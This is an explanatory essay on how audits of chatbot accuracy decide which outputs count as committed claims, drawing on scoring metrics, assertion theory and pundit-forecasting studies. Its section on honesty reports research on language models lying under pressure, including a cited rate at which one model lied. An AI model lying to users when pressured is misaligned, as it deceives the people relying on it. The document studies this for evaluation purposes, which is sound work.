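# Which AI outputs count as committed claims when scoring a track record

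## What a track-record audit counts

A track-record audit compares an artificial intelligence model's outputs over some period with what was true. Most of the models audited are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, and the chatbots that companies build on them. Fact-checkers, academic groups and testing firms all run such audits, and the headline result is often a single percentage. That percentage depends both on the model and on how the auditors classify its outputs. Before they can mark an output right or wrong, they have to decide whether it counts as a claim at all, and how firm a claim it is.

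Auditors start with a log of prompts and replies and pull out candidate statements, the stretches of text that might be claims. They check each one against evidence, record a verdict, and then combine the verdicts into a score. A written counting rule sets which outputs they score, how they split them, how firmly they read them, and how they score a non-answer (a refusal, an "I don't know", or an evasion). Auditors use the rule to identify committed claims, which are statements that others can fairly hold the speaker to, so a false one counts against the speaker. What commits a speaker, and whether a language model can commit itself to anything, are questions for the theory of assertion.

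### One reply, three counts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local landmark, and it replies, "Kellbrook Bridge opened on 4 May 1932 and replaced a ferry. I think the engineer was Ada Whitlock. At a guess, it cost about £200,000. The ferryman has been sulking ever since." Suppose the date, the ferry and the cost are correct, but the engineer was somebody else.

A strict auditor counts one claim. She counts each sentence as a single claim, and only the opening sentence is stated without reservation. An equally careful colleague counts four. He also excludes the joke, but he splits the opening sentence into two claims, because the bridge could have opened on that date without replacing a ferry. He also counts the "I think" statement and the guess, since the user will probably remember both as facts. After discussing it, they might agree to count two claims, the opening sentence and the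 "I think" statement, and to exclude guesses.

| Rule | Claims counted | True | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sentences only, unsplit | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Firm sentences and "I think", unsplit | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Guesses as well, sentences split | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Trained annotators disagree in a similar way. *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking the factual accuracy of conversations turn by turn, compared its own annotators' labels with those in existing datasets. Its annotators chose "unverifiable" for 52 turns that were labeled "verifiable" in the datasets. Of those turns, 18 consisted mainly of subjective statements or expressions of uncertainty.

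### Where the counting rule acts

Auditors make four decisions, whether or not they write them down: which outputs to include, how to split them into claims, how strongly to read each claim, and what to do with non-answers.

An audit has to decide which outputs to admit before it reads their sentences for claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news at the time. It uses neutral questions, leading questions that assume the falsehood, and requests written as if from a "malign actor" who wants propaganda. Critics have objected that the last two provoke the falsehoods they measure. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users include partisans and propagandists, so the prompts reflect real use. That defence is fair if the audit measures the harm a chatbot can do, but weaker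 if it measures what the model would itself put forward as true, because an article written to a propagandist's order may not be the model's own claim, just as an actor's lines are not the actor's. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, left out obvious role-play and prompts such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

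The method used to split an output into claims can change the sample size several times over. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran four automatic extraction methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims, depending on the method. The score can change too. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to one fixed set of biographies and got different factuality scores.

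How strongly to read a claim depends mostly on its hedges, words such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken a statement or the speaker's commitment to it. Metropolitansky and Larson's proposed method discards a sentence saying that a treatment "could" revolutionise transplantation, as speculation. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a simpler rule, a text search that counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains "not sure", "unsure" or one of a few similar phrases. The rule has the advantage that anyone can apply it and get the same result, but that result depends on where the hedge appears. "I'm not sure, but it was Whitlock" counts as no answer, while "It was Whitlock. I'm not sure, though" counts as a full one. "I think it was Whitlock" also counts in full, since "I think" is not on the list.

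Counting non-answers as failures can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which adds non-responses to false claims, therefore fell from 49% to 35%, as its press release noted (NewsGuard, 2025). The chatbots got worse by the first measure and better by the second. The year-on-year change should be read cautiously, because NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported that the fail rate dropped from 40% to 25% between June and July 2025, as large a change in one month as the improvement over the whole year. But the reversal follows from how the two rates are calculated, so it holds for these two audits whatever the underlying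 trend.

Many tests of AI ability count declining to answer as a failure, without any discussion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that four of the five scenarios in HELM Capabilities, a widely used suite of tests, give virtually no credit for "I don't know".

### Hit rate, coverage, Brier score and calibration error

Two of the standard measures need only verdicts.

Hit rate = true counted claims ÷ all counted claims

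Coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

If a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its hit rate is 72/80, or 90%, and its coverage is 80%. For free text rather than a list of questions, coverage is the share of candidate statements that the counting rule includes in the score. The two figures belong together because a system can usually raise one by lowering the other. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) formalizes this trade-off using definitions from earlier work on systems that may decline to answer. It pairs a classifier f, which produces answers, with a selection function g, which equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it returns "don't know". Coverage is the average of g, and error is averaged over answered items only, so it equals one minus the hit rate.

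In their experiments, an image-recognition network sorted photographs into ten classes with a hit rate of about 93.5% when it had to answer every time. When it could decline pictures on which its confidence was low, it answered about 79% of them and its hit rate rose above 99%, although it had not become any better at classifying pictures. A hit rate is therefore close to uninterpretable without its coverage, the share of cases answered.

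The other two measures need a number for how confident the speaker was. The Brier score takes the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and averages over N claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A claim made at 80% costs 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, and lower is better. The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", that is, into forecasting something other than what they expected. His score removes the temptation. If a forecaster thinks rain has probability q and states p, the expected score works out at (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and the forecaster can do nothing about the second term. The best policy is to state p = q. (Brier's own formula adds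 up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The version above is half of it.)

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. To measure departures from this, auditors sort claims into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between hit rate and average confidence, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the claims:

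Calibration error = Σ over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |hit rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Calibration error depends on how claims are grouped into confidence bins. An audit might score 50 claims made at 70% confidence and 50 made at 90%, with 40 true in each group. If each group has its own bin, both hit rates are 80%, each is 10 points from the stated confidence, and the calibration error is 0.10. If all 100 claims share one bin, the average confidence and the hit rate are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is 0.17 either way because it doesn't use bins. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests the stated confidence of commercial models, uses ten equal bins and warns that the results are sensitive to that choice.

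*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out another limitation of calibration error. A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has a calibration error of zero, but that confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Most chatbot replies contain no percentages, so these two measures require an imputed probability, a number that readers or another model assign to the words. The sentence about Ada Whitlock was false, so an auditor who reads its "I think" as 70% gives the chatbot a penalty of 0.49, while one who reads it as 90% gives a penalty of 0.81.

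### A sincere mistake is not a lie

Coverage only counts answers, while the other three measures compare statements with the world. Honesty depends on whether statements match what the speaker believes, so a speaker can do well on accuracy and badly on honesty, or the reverse. Ren and colleagues distinguish between a model's statement, its belief and the truth. They call a belief inaccurate if it differs from the truth, and a statement a lie if it differs from the belief and is made to get the listener to accept it.

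If the chatbot names Whitlock whenever anyone asks neutrally, its answer about the engineer was inaccurate but honest. Now suppose a user presses the chatbot to credit someone else in a press release, the chatbot complies, and that person happens to be the real engineer. The statement is a lie on this definition, even though it is true and raises the hit rate.

Accuracy and honesty also differ in practice. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are no guide to current systems. But they support Ren and colleagues' criticism of AI developers for presenting tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty.

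A model's beliefs are hard to identify. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, which is workable but leaves room for doubt about whether a program believes anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes a less demanding standard, truthfulness, which requires AI systems to mostly avoid stating falsehoods. Above all, they should avoid "negligent" falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. An auditor can apply much of this standard without looking inside the model, but whether it is the right standard remains in dispute. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty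 applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, and that the norms of honesty for AI are unclear because AI's social role is unclear.

### What the audit is for

Much of the disagreement over counting rules is about the purpose of the audit. Some audits exist to tell the public when to rely on a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that about 10% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, and about half of the US adults who do reported seeing information they believed was inaccurate. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Every sentence in such a reply could be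 true of England and still mislead a reader in Scotland, so an audit meant to guide reliance has to count what an ordinary reader would take from the reply, including the effect of missing caveats.

An audit of knowledge measures what a model can get right, so its scoring rule can ignore tone. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 difficult questions to 36 models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the largest share of all questions correctly, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but ranked first on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The index is useful for choosing a model to trust, while the share of correct answers is closer to a measure of knowledge. Even that share is imperfect, because the models were told to abstain unless they were confident, and a cautious model may have declined questions it would have got right.

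In an honesty test, a falsehood counts against the model only if it contradicts the model's belief. Ren and colleagues score honesty as the share of cases without a lie, and they do not count evasions as lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and so scored about 73%, but neither it nor any other model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The rest of its score came from cases where it evaded, refused or showed no consistent belief.

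## When an utterance commits the speaker, and whether a model can be committed

Whether a sentence commits the speaker depends on how they use it. A historian who writes "Kellbrook Bridge opened on 4 May 1932" in a guidebook is responsible for the date's accuracy. A child who copies the sentence out as handwriting practice is not, and neither is someone who says, "If Kellbrook Bridge opened on 4 May 1932, the plaque is wrong." Philosophers call the historian's act assertion, but they disagree about what assertion is. An auditor can use their rival accounts to find questions to ask about a chatbot's reply without settling the disagreement.

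### What a speaker takes on

J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, argued in *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) that stating something is an act, as promising and betting are, and that it restricts what the speaker can say later. He gave up his initial contrast between statements and utterances that do something. Someone who states that the cat is on the mat can't go on to deny that the mat is underneath the cat. Austin also thought a speaker must be in a position to state something. If a person who hasn't looked announces that there are fifty people in the next room, her listeners can only take her to be guessing.

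In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle builds on Austin's work to classify speech acts. He writes that the point of statements and similar acts is "to commit the speaker (in varying degrees) to something's being the case". A guess that Bill stole the money has the same point as a solemn oath that he did, but is weaker, and Searle allows that the degree of commitment may be zero. Each such act also expresses a belief, even if the speaker is insincere. That is why it sounds odd to say "I state that p but do not believe that p", where p stands for any claim.

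Searle and Daniel Vanderveken later added that stronger speech acts, such as swearing, include plain assertion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, someone who says "I swear that I am a certified forklift operator" has also claimed to be one. Their scale suits an auditor who wants to treat firmness as a matter of degree, but it doesn't specify how firm a statement must be before she should count it.

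Searle had earlier described an assertion as an undertaking to the effect that p, which leaves open what the speaker undertakes to do. Brandom (2019), in *Asserting*, an essay first published in 1983, answers that a speaker who asserts p takes on a duty to justify it if challenged. She also licenses other people to repeat p, draw conclusions from it, and refer any challenge back to her. Suppose Ann tells Ben when the bridge opened, Ben tells Carol, and Carol asks him how he knows. Ben may answer that Ann told him, and Carol should then put any further questions to Ann. If Ann has no reasons to give, Ben loses the licence and has to defend the date himself.

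Brandom admits exceptions, which he calls bare assertions. Nobody may properly challenge the Pope when he speaks ex cathedra, and a religious enthusiast may admit that he can't justify what he insists on. Such speakers still invite others to take their word, but Brandom argues that bare assertions depend on a community in which most people do defend what they assert. That seems right, so an auditor shouldn't drop a claim merely because the chatbot failed to support it when asked.

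Brandom concentrates on what follows an assertion, while Timothy Williamson asks what entitles a speaker to make one. In *Knowing and asserting* (1996), he argues that the knowledge norm defines assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess: assert p only if you know p. He compares asserting without knowledge to giving an order without the authority to do so (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*).

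Part of Williamson's evidence comes from lotteries. It seems wrong to tell a ticket-holder flatly "Your ticket did not win" based only on the odds, however long they are. He also points out that "How do you know that?" is a natural response to an assertion. His critics reply that "Are you sure?" is equally natural, and by the same reasoning would make certainty the rule. They also describe a woman who reads the right time off a clock without realizing that it stopped days ago. She doesn't know the time, yet it seems proper for her to state it. Many of these critics prefer a justification norm, which requires only good reasons.

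The choice of norm matters less to an audit than one might expect. Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows, but that an assertion that breaks this rule is still an assertion. Someone who thinks the rule requires justification instead of knowledge can agree that breaking it doesn't stop an utterance from being an assertion. A chatbot's lack of knowledge therefore doesn't exempt its outputs from scoring.

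Robert Stalnaker models how an assertion changes a conversation. The participants share a common ground, the set of propositions they take for granted, which Stalnaker represents as the possible worlds where all of those propositions are true. When they accept an assertion, they add its content to the common ground and discard the worlds where it is false. If they hadn't settled whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, accepting the guidebook's sentence removes the 1931 worlds. The model explains why asserting what everyone already presupposes is pointless. But people also add to the common ground when they conjecture or assume something for the sake of argument, so the model doesn't distinguish assertion from these other acts. An auditor who relied on it alone would have to score "Suppose the bridge cost £200,000" as a claim.

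### Three tests for a committed claim

An auditor can turn these accounts into three tests.

- **Challenge:** may a reader properly ask the speaker for reasons to believe p? This is Brandom's duty to justify.
- **Retraction:** if p turns out to be false, must the speaker take something back? John MacFarlane, who revised Brandom's account, holds that a speaker can escape the duty to defend a claim only by withdrawing it.
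- **Lie:** would the speaker be lying if she disbelieved p? This follows from Searle's point that assertion expresses belief.

The table applies them to six ways of conveying that Ada Whitlock was the engineer of Kellbrook Bridge.

| Form | Example | Challenge | Retraction | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | "The engineer was Ada Whitlock." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probably p | "The engineer was probably Ada Whitlock." | Yes, for evidence that it is likely | Not if the evidence made it likely | Yes, if she thought it unlikely |
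| I think p | "I think the engineer was Ada Whitlock." | Yes, but weak reasons will do | Yes | Yes |
| Guess on request | "If you want a guess, Ada Whitlock." | No | No | Not normally |
| Presupposition | "Ada Whitlock regretted building the bridge." | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Implied message | Asked who the engineer was: "The council hired Ada Whitlock that spring." | Yes, but she can deny having meant it | She should correct the impression | Usually misleading, not lying |

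These are judgments about ordinary English, and several are open to argument. "Probably" is awkward to score because one wrong outcome doesn't refute the statement. If Whitlock turns out not to have been the engineer, the speaker can fairly reply that the evidence pointed to her. The speaker is still committed to a likelihood, but an auditor can check it only over many such statements.

"I think" lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its subject, even though the phrase looks like a report on the speaker's mind. Austin wrote that if someone says "I think he did it", it is rude to reply "That's a statement about you". If a chatbot says "I think the bridge's engineer was Whitlock", the auditor should therefore check whether the engineer was Whitlock.

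Theorists disagree about guesses. Searle puts "I guess Bill stole the money" on the same scale as swearing to it, whereas *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of language models, treats guessing as a non-assertive act that commits the speaker in some other way. A person who asks for a guess has excused the speaker from giving reasons, but a volunteered guess is closer to a weak claim. In the Kellbrook reply, the chatbot volunteered "At a guess, it cost about £200,000", and a user could fairly ask what the figure was based on. Under the tests, the reply's opening sentence and its "I think" statement count as committed claims, and the joke about the ferryman does not. The guess about the cost is a judgment call, which the counting rule should record.

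As Austin's remark about the next room shows, a speaker can state a guess as flatly as a fact. Listeners who know she hasn't looked will discount it. Users of a chatbot often can't tell which facts it is in a position to state, so they can't discount its guesses in the same way. That is a good reason to score unhedged statements at face value.

Presuppositions are easy for an auditor to miss because the sentence seems to be about something else. The usual way to detect one is to negate the sentence. "Ada Whitlock didn't regret building the bridge" still presupposes that she built it. Gottlob Frege, the logician who first analyzed such cases, held that the speaker doesn't assert what she presupposes. Austin went further and thought that a statement about something that doesn't exist, such as "The present King of France is bald", is better called void than false. An auditor who followed him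 would discard a chatbot's summary of a report that nobody wrote, so the invention wouldn't count against the chatbot. The first two tests give a more sensible result, since a reader can ask where the report is, and the speaker has to withdraw the summary if the report doesn't exist.

The listener has to work out part of an implied message, which leaves the speaker room to disown it. H. Paul Grice developed the theory of such messages, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a speaker who is asked where John spends the summer and answers "Somewhere in Canada". She implies, without saying, that she doesn't know where in Canada.

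### What listeners hold speakers to

Experiments suggest that listeners penalize speakers roughly in line with how firmly they spoke. Vullioud and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), gave participants the same advice from two people, one confident and one hesitant. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice turned out to be wrong, they ended up trusting the hesitant adviser more than the confident one. In two further experiments, advisers lost more trust when participants had followed them because they sounded confident than when participants had done so for another reason, such as competence. Hedging therefore protects a speaker's reputation but persuades fewer people.

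Mazzarella and colleagues used a similar method in *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (2018). Their speakers conveyed a false message by stating, presupposing or implying it, and participants then decided whom to trust. They were more likely to trust a speaker who had only implied the falsehood than one who had stated or presupposed it. This supports treating presuppositions as committed claims, even if Frege was right that they are not asserted.

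Bonalumi and colleagues reached a different view of implied messages in *Commitment and communication* (2020). In three studies of promises, participants held speakers to what they meant, including what they left implicit, and the commitment depended heavily on how much the listener would rely on the promise. The results can be partly reconciled, since a listener may hold a speaker to an implied message and still trust her more than someone who stated the same falsehood outright. Promises are also a special case, because the speaker controls whether they come true. But the finding about reliance still counts against any rule that scores only the literal words, especially when a user is likely to act on the answer.

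Holding a speaker to a claim is different from thinking she was wrong to make it. John Turri tested the second kind of judgment in 2013 with a story about Maria, a watch collector whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex. A guest asks whether she owns one. Most participants answered that Maria should not tell him she does, which seemed to support a norm of truth or knowledge. Reuter and Brössel (2019) objected that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes mistaken, and that Turri should have asked what she was permitted to say rather than what she should say. When they changed these features, most participants answered that Maria was permitted to tell the guest she owned one.

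Kneer (2017) also found that an overwhelming majority of participants accepted well-founded but false statements, although they did not think a hunch was a good enough basis for an assertion. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) found that Turri's participants had interpreted "should" as being about what would serve Maria's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the latest studies favor the justification norm but do not settle the matter. If these studies are right, a hit rate does not measure blame, because it counts every false claim against the speaker, including those she had excellent reasons to make.

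### Can a language model be committed?

The theories and experiments so far concern people, and it is disputed whether any of them apply to chatbots. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) present the case on both sides, then argue that chatbots are at the edge of assertion.

They find three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, companies train some models to produce true and informative sentences, so informing people is arguably part of their outputs' purpose. Second, chatbots seem to switch between telling, joking, quoting and writing fiction, and people worry about falsehoods in some of these modes but not others. Third, chatbots mostly behave as speakers should after making a claim. They explain it, defend it against objections, avoid blatantly contradicting it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is unsupported. The challenge and retraction tests concern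 this kind of behavior, which a thermometer or a recorded message is incapable of.

#### Understanding and intention

One objection is that a speaker must understand what she asserts, and a system trained on text has no grasp of what words such as "red" refer to. Williams and Bayne answer that understanding comes in degrees. A blind person can partly grasp "red" from its connections with other concepts, and concepts such as infinity or permission depend little on the senses. They add that most leading systems now also process images and sound.

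Reto Gubelmann makes a different objection in a 2024 paper whose title says that speech acts are beyond language models "for now". According to Williams and Bayne, he argues that models cannot form the intentions that speech acts require, and that they have no interests of their own. If ants' tracks in the sand happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad", nobody would have said anything, because the ants had no intention of saying it. On Gubelmann's view, a model's output can still have meaning. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, describes another paper in which Gubelmann argues that words get their meaning from a community's norms of use, and that these norms leave traces in the training data for models to learn. The two papers suggest that a chatbot can produce a meaningful sentence that nobody has asserted, much like the child's handwriting exercise.

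The best reply to Gubelmann comes from experiments on what happens inside models. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns of internal activity, in two models of Meta's LLaMA family, that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Todd and colleagues (2023) found internal states that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and could start or interrupt the task by altering them. Williams and Bayne consider the truth-tracking patterns somewhat like beliefs, and think the task states play part of the role of intentions. The ants have no comparable states. But a state that steers a model through a task is not an interest of the model's own, so these experiments don't answer the point about interests.

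#### Sanctions

Probably the most demanding objection also concerns interests. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. They argue that a language model that has had only its first round of training fails the first requirement, and that a model trained further for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

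Their idea of a sanction requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. They accept that users track how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to people's assessments. To show why this isn't enough, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After a certain number of complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its reputation, in a way, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. They think it lacks any interest that a bad reputation could harm, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots have one. Schlangen (2025) makes the same point in slides for a keynote lecture: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment."

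Williams and Bayne reply with the example of a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today. She only partly grasps the norms of assertion, isn't sensitive to her credibility in the way an adult would be, and suffers no serious harm from losing it. Yet she seems to be doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and put chatbots' outputs in the same category, though chatbots have a different mix of abilities. A thermometer doesn't qualify because it can't explain or defend a reading and has nothing like a belief.

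Green and Michel (2022) doubt that it makes clear sense to call something a speech act in part, since one either promises or doesn't. Toddlers are a strong counterexample, because there seems to be no day on which a child first becomes able to assert. But the reply to Butlin and Viebahn accepts that chatbots are not fully open to sanction. It shows that this need not exclude them from assertion altogether, but it doesn't help an auditor decide which of their outputs to count.

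#### Changing the theory

Another response is to fault the theories of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. We naturally say that the system "says" she is a poor risk, and the bank acts on it. Cappelen and Dever want theories of meaning that explain such cases without assuming a human speaker. They think existing theories of assertion are too closely tied to human communication, and they predict that a more abstract notion will fit machines.

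Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither construct the abstract theory nor show that it is better than the existing ones. The objection is fair as philosophy, but an auditor can adopt an abstract notion of assertion for a limited purpose without claiming that it captures what assertion really is.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) formulates the "quasi-assertion" reply on behalf of people who think that chatbots can assert, although he rejects it. According to this reply, even if assertion requires belief, decision and intention, and models have none of them, a model's sentence may still pass on information in the same way that a person's does. The reply draws on an example from Freiman and Miller, in which an airport loudspeaker carries the same announcement from an employee one day and a computer the next. Passengers learn where to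 go in the same way both times. On this view, calling the computer's announcement a quasi-assertion rather than an assertion is only a difference in wording.

Almotahari thinks the difference between the two cases is more than verbal. When people pass on knowledge by giving their word, they cooperate, and a cooperative speaker considers what the listener is trying to find out and acts accordingly. He calls this disposition discursive respect. We owe respect in return to those who show it to us in a joint activity. He argues that we don't owe present-day models that respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and therefore can't cooperate in the required sense or assert. Someone defending the view that models can assert might suggest that they have "quasi-respect", a mere disposition to serve the user's goals. Almotahari replies that anything that could serve the same function as respect would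 also earn respect in return.

Readers who think a system could reliably serve someone's goals without having moral standing will disagree with him here. His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. He reserves the word "assertion" for one particular way of passing on knowledge and acknowledges that others might use it more broadly. He also allows that models might inform us as reliable clocks do, so an airport passenger would have no reason to object to his view.

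#### Speaking for somebody else

Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or else with nobody. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her out for flour; the request is his, even though she voices it. Williams and Bayne reply that an ordinary chatbot conversation has nobody in the father's role, because no human composed the answer or decided to give it. The comparison works better for a police department that endorses in advance whatever fines its system issues. Even there, it shows who must answer for a falsehood, a question that has also reached the courts, but not which outputs are claims.

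### Reliance and lying

An audit that tells people when to rely on a chatbot can take the airport passenger's point of view and score what a reader would understand from the reply. This doesn't require the model to have beliefs. A reader can ask for reasons, and someone can correct the record, whether or not the model cares about being wrong.

The auditor can use the lie test if she applies it to the wording. She imagines a person who writes the same sentence in the same context while believing it is false. If that person would be lying, the sentence presents something as true and belongs in the count. The test does not show whether the model that produced the sentence was honest.

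To find that the model itself lied, the auditor has to show that the statement contradicts something in the model. That could be the internal patterns that Marks and Tegmark found, or the consistent answers that Ren and colleagues treat as beliefs. It doesn't have to be a belief in the full human sense, but it has to be stable enough to identify separately from the statement being tested. Otherwise the auditor can't tell a lie from a change of answer.

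## How pundits and futurists have been scored

Researchers were scoring political experts, newspaper columnists and futurists long before chatbots were audited. They could assume that their subjects were able to make assertions, but they still had to choose a rule for which statements to count. Several published their counts in enough detail to show how much a forecaster's score depends on that rule.

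### Asking experts for numbers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided having to interpret prose by asking experts for numbers. In the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which ran for almost twenty years, 284 experts made 82,361 forecasts at his request. As Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. Someone who answers 7, 2 and 1 has stated probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, so a grader doesn't have to decide what she meant by "probably" or whether she was forecasting at all.

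Philip Tetlock found that experts were overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that when they were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

Tetlock also recorded how experts explained their misses. The investment-research site CXO Advisory lists the excuses as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". Accepting any of them would mean changing the counting rule after the result is in. An expert who cites timing wants credit for events that come late, and one who cites a close call wants some credit for a near miss. Only the bad-luck excuse can be tested with numerical forecasts. Someone who is 90% sure should expect to miss one time in ten, so luck may well explain any particular failure, but it doesn't explain missing three in ten over thousands of such forecasts.

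Experts used the close-call excuse selectively. Tetlock (1998) found in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* that observers of world politics rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their preferred theories. His subtitle sums up their attitude as "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". The habit was strongest among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity. In fairness, a grader who gives credit for near misses should also take some away for narrow hits, but few graders do.

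Tetlock's design has a weakness for auditors because it measures elicited confidence, the number someone gives when asked. A pundit might tell a television audience that a government is finished and then give Tetlock a 6 out of 10. The score would count only the 6 out of 10, which the audience never heard.

### Scoring what pundits volunteer

*Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a 2011 Hamilton College study by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, instead scored predictions that American pundits and politicians had volunteered between September 2007 and December 2008, a period that included the presidential election.

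The five analysts started with 22 widely read columnists (ten liberal, ten conservative and two independent) and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the Sunday talk shows of NBC, ABC and CBS. Two names were on both lists, which left 56 people. The analysts drew their subjects at random from these and ended up with 26. They read a random sample of each columnist's columns, normally 20, and every transcript for each talk-show guest, or a random 20 if there were more. They replaced anyone who made fewer than five testable predictions, so the study provides little evidence about pundits who rarely commit themselves.

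The analysts compiled a dictionary of predictive language to find predictions and judge how firm they were. They rated each expression from 1 (the event will not happen) to 5 (it certainly will), and treated a 3, which meant the speaker was noncommittal, as a hedge. When they found a new expression, each analyst proposed a number and they used the average. They deleted "would" from the dictionary because speakers mostly used it for hypotheticals, such as whom Hillary Clinton would have chosen as her running mate if she had won the primaries.

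The analysts dropped any conditional prediction whose "if" part did not come true, such as "If Palin becomes president, X will follow". This was the right decision, because such predictions were never tested, but the stated reason was mistaken. The analysts reasoned that when the "if" part fails, the "then" part is "by default inaccurate as well". However, X might happen anyway, and the columnist never said what would follow if Palin lost. The analysts kept conditionals whose "if" part came true, and these turned out wrong slightly more often than other predictions.

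Two analysts coded each person separately, then compared notes, agreed on a final list and removed anything untestable. The study does not report how often they disagreed. The final score was:

Score = 10 × (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + hedged)

The economist Paul Krugman got 15 predictions right, got one wrong and hedged one, so he scored 10 × (15 − 1)/17, or 8.2, the highest of the 26. The columnist Cal Thomas came last with −8.7.

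This formula uses only the direction of a prediction. A "probably" gains or loses as many points as a "certainly", as Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike the Brier score, the formula doesn't reward a speaker for expressing her actual uncertainty. Suppose she thinks an event is 55% likely. Predicting it flatly earns an average of 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1 points (before the multiplication by ten), while hedging earns nothing. The formula therefore favors stating a weak hunch boldly over honestly saying "it could go either way". Donaldson and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted to reward predictions definite enough to be useful.

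### Leaving the hedges out

A hedge earns no points but still counts in the denominator, so it pulls the score toward zero. The study classed the nine people who scored above five as "good". The last column of the table, which is not from the study, shows their scores recalculated from the published counts with only right and wrong predictions in the denominator.

| Name | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Published score | Recalculated without hedges (rank) |
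|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 8.8 (joint 2nd) |
| Maureen Dowd | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7.3 | 8.0 (4th) |
| Ed Rendell | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7.0 | 8.8 (joint 2nd) |
| Chuck Schumer | 11 | 2 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 (8th) |
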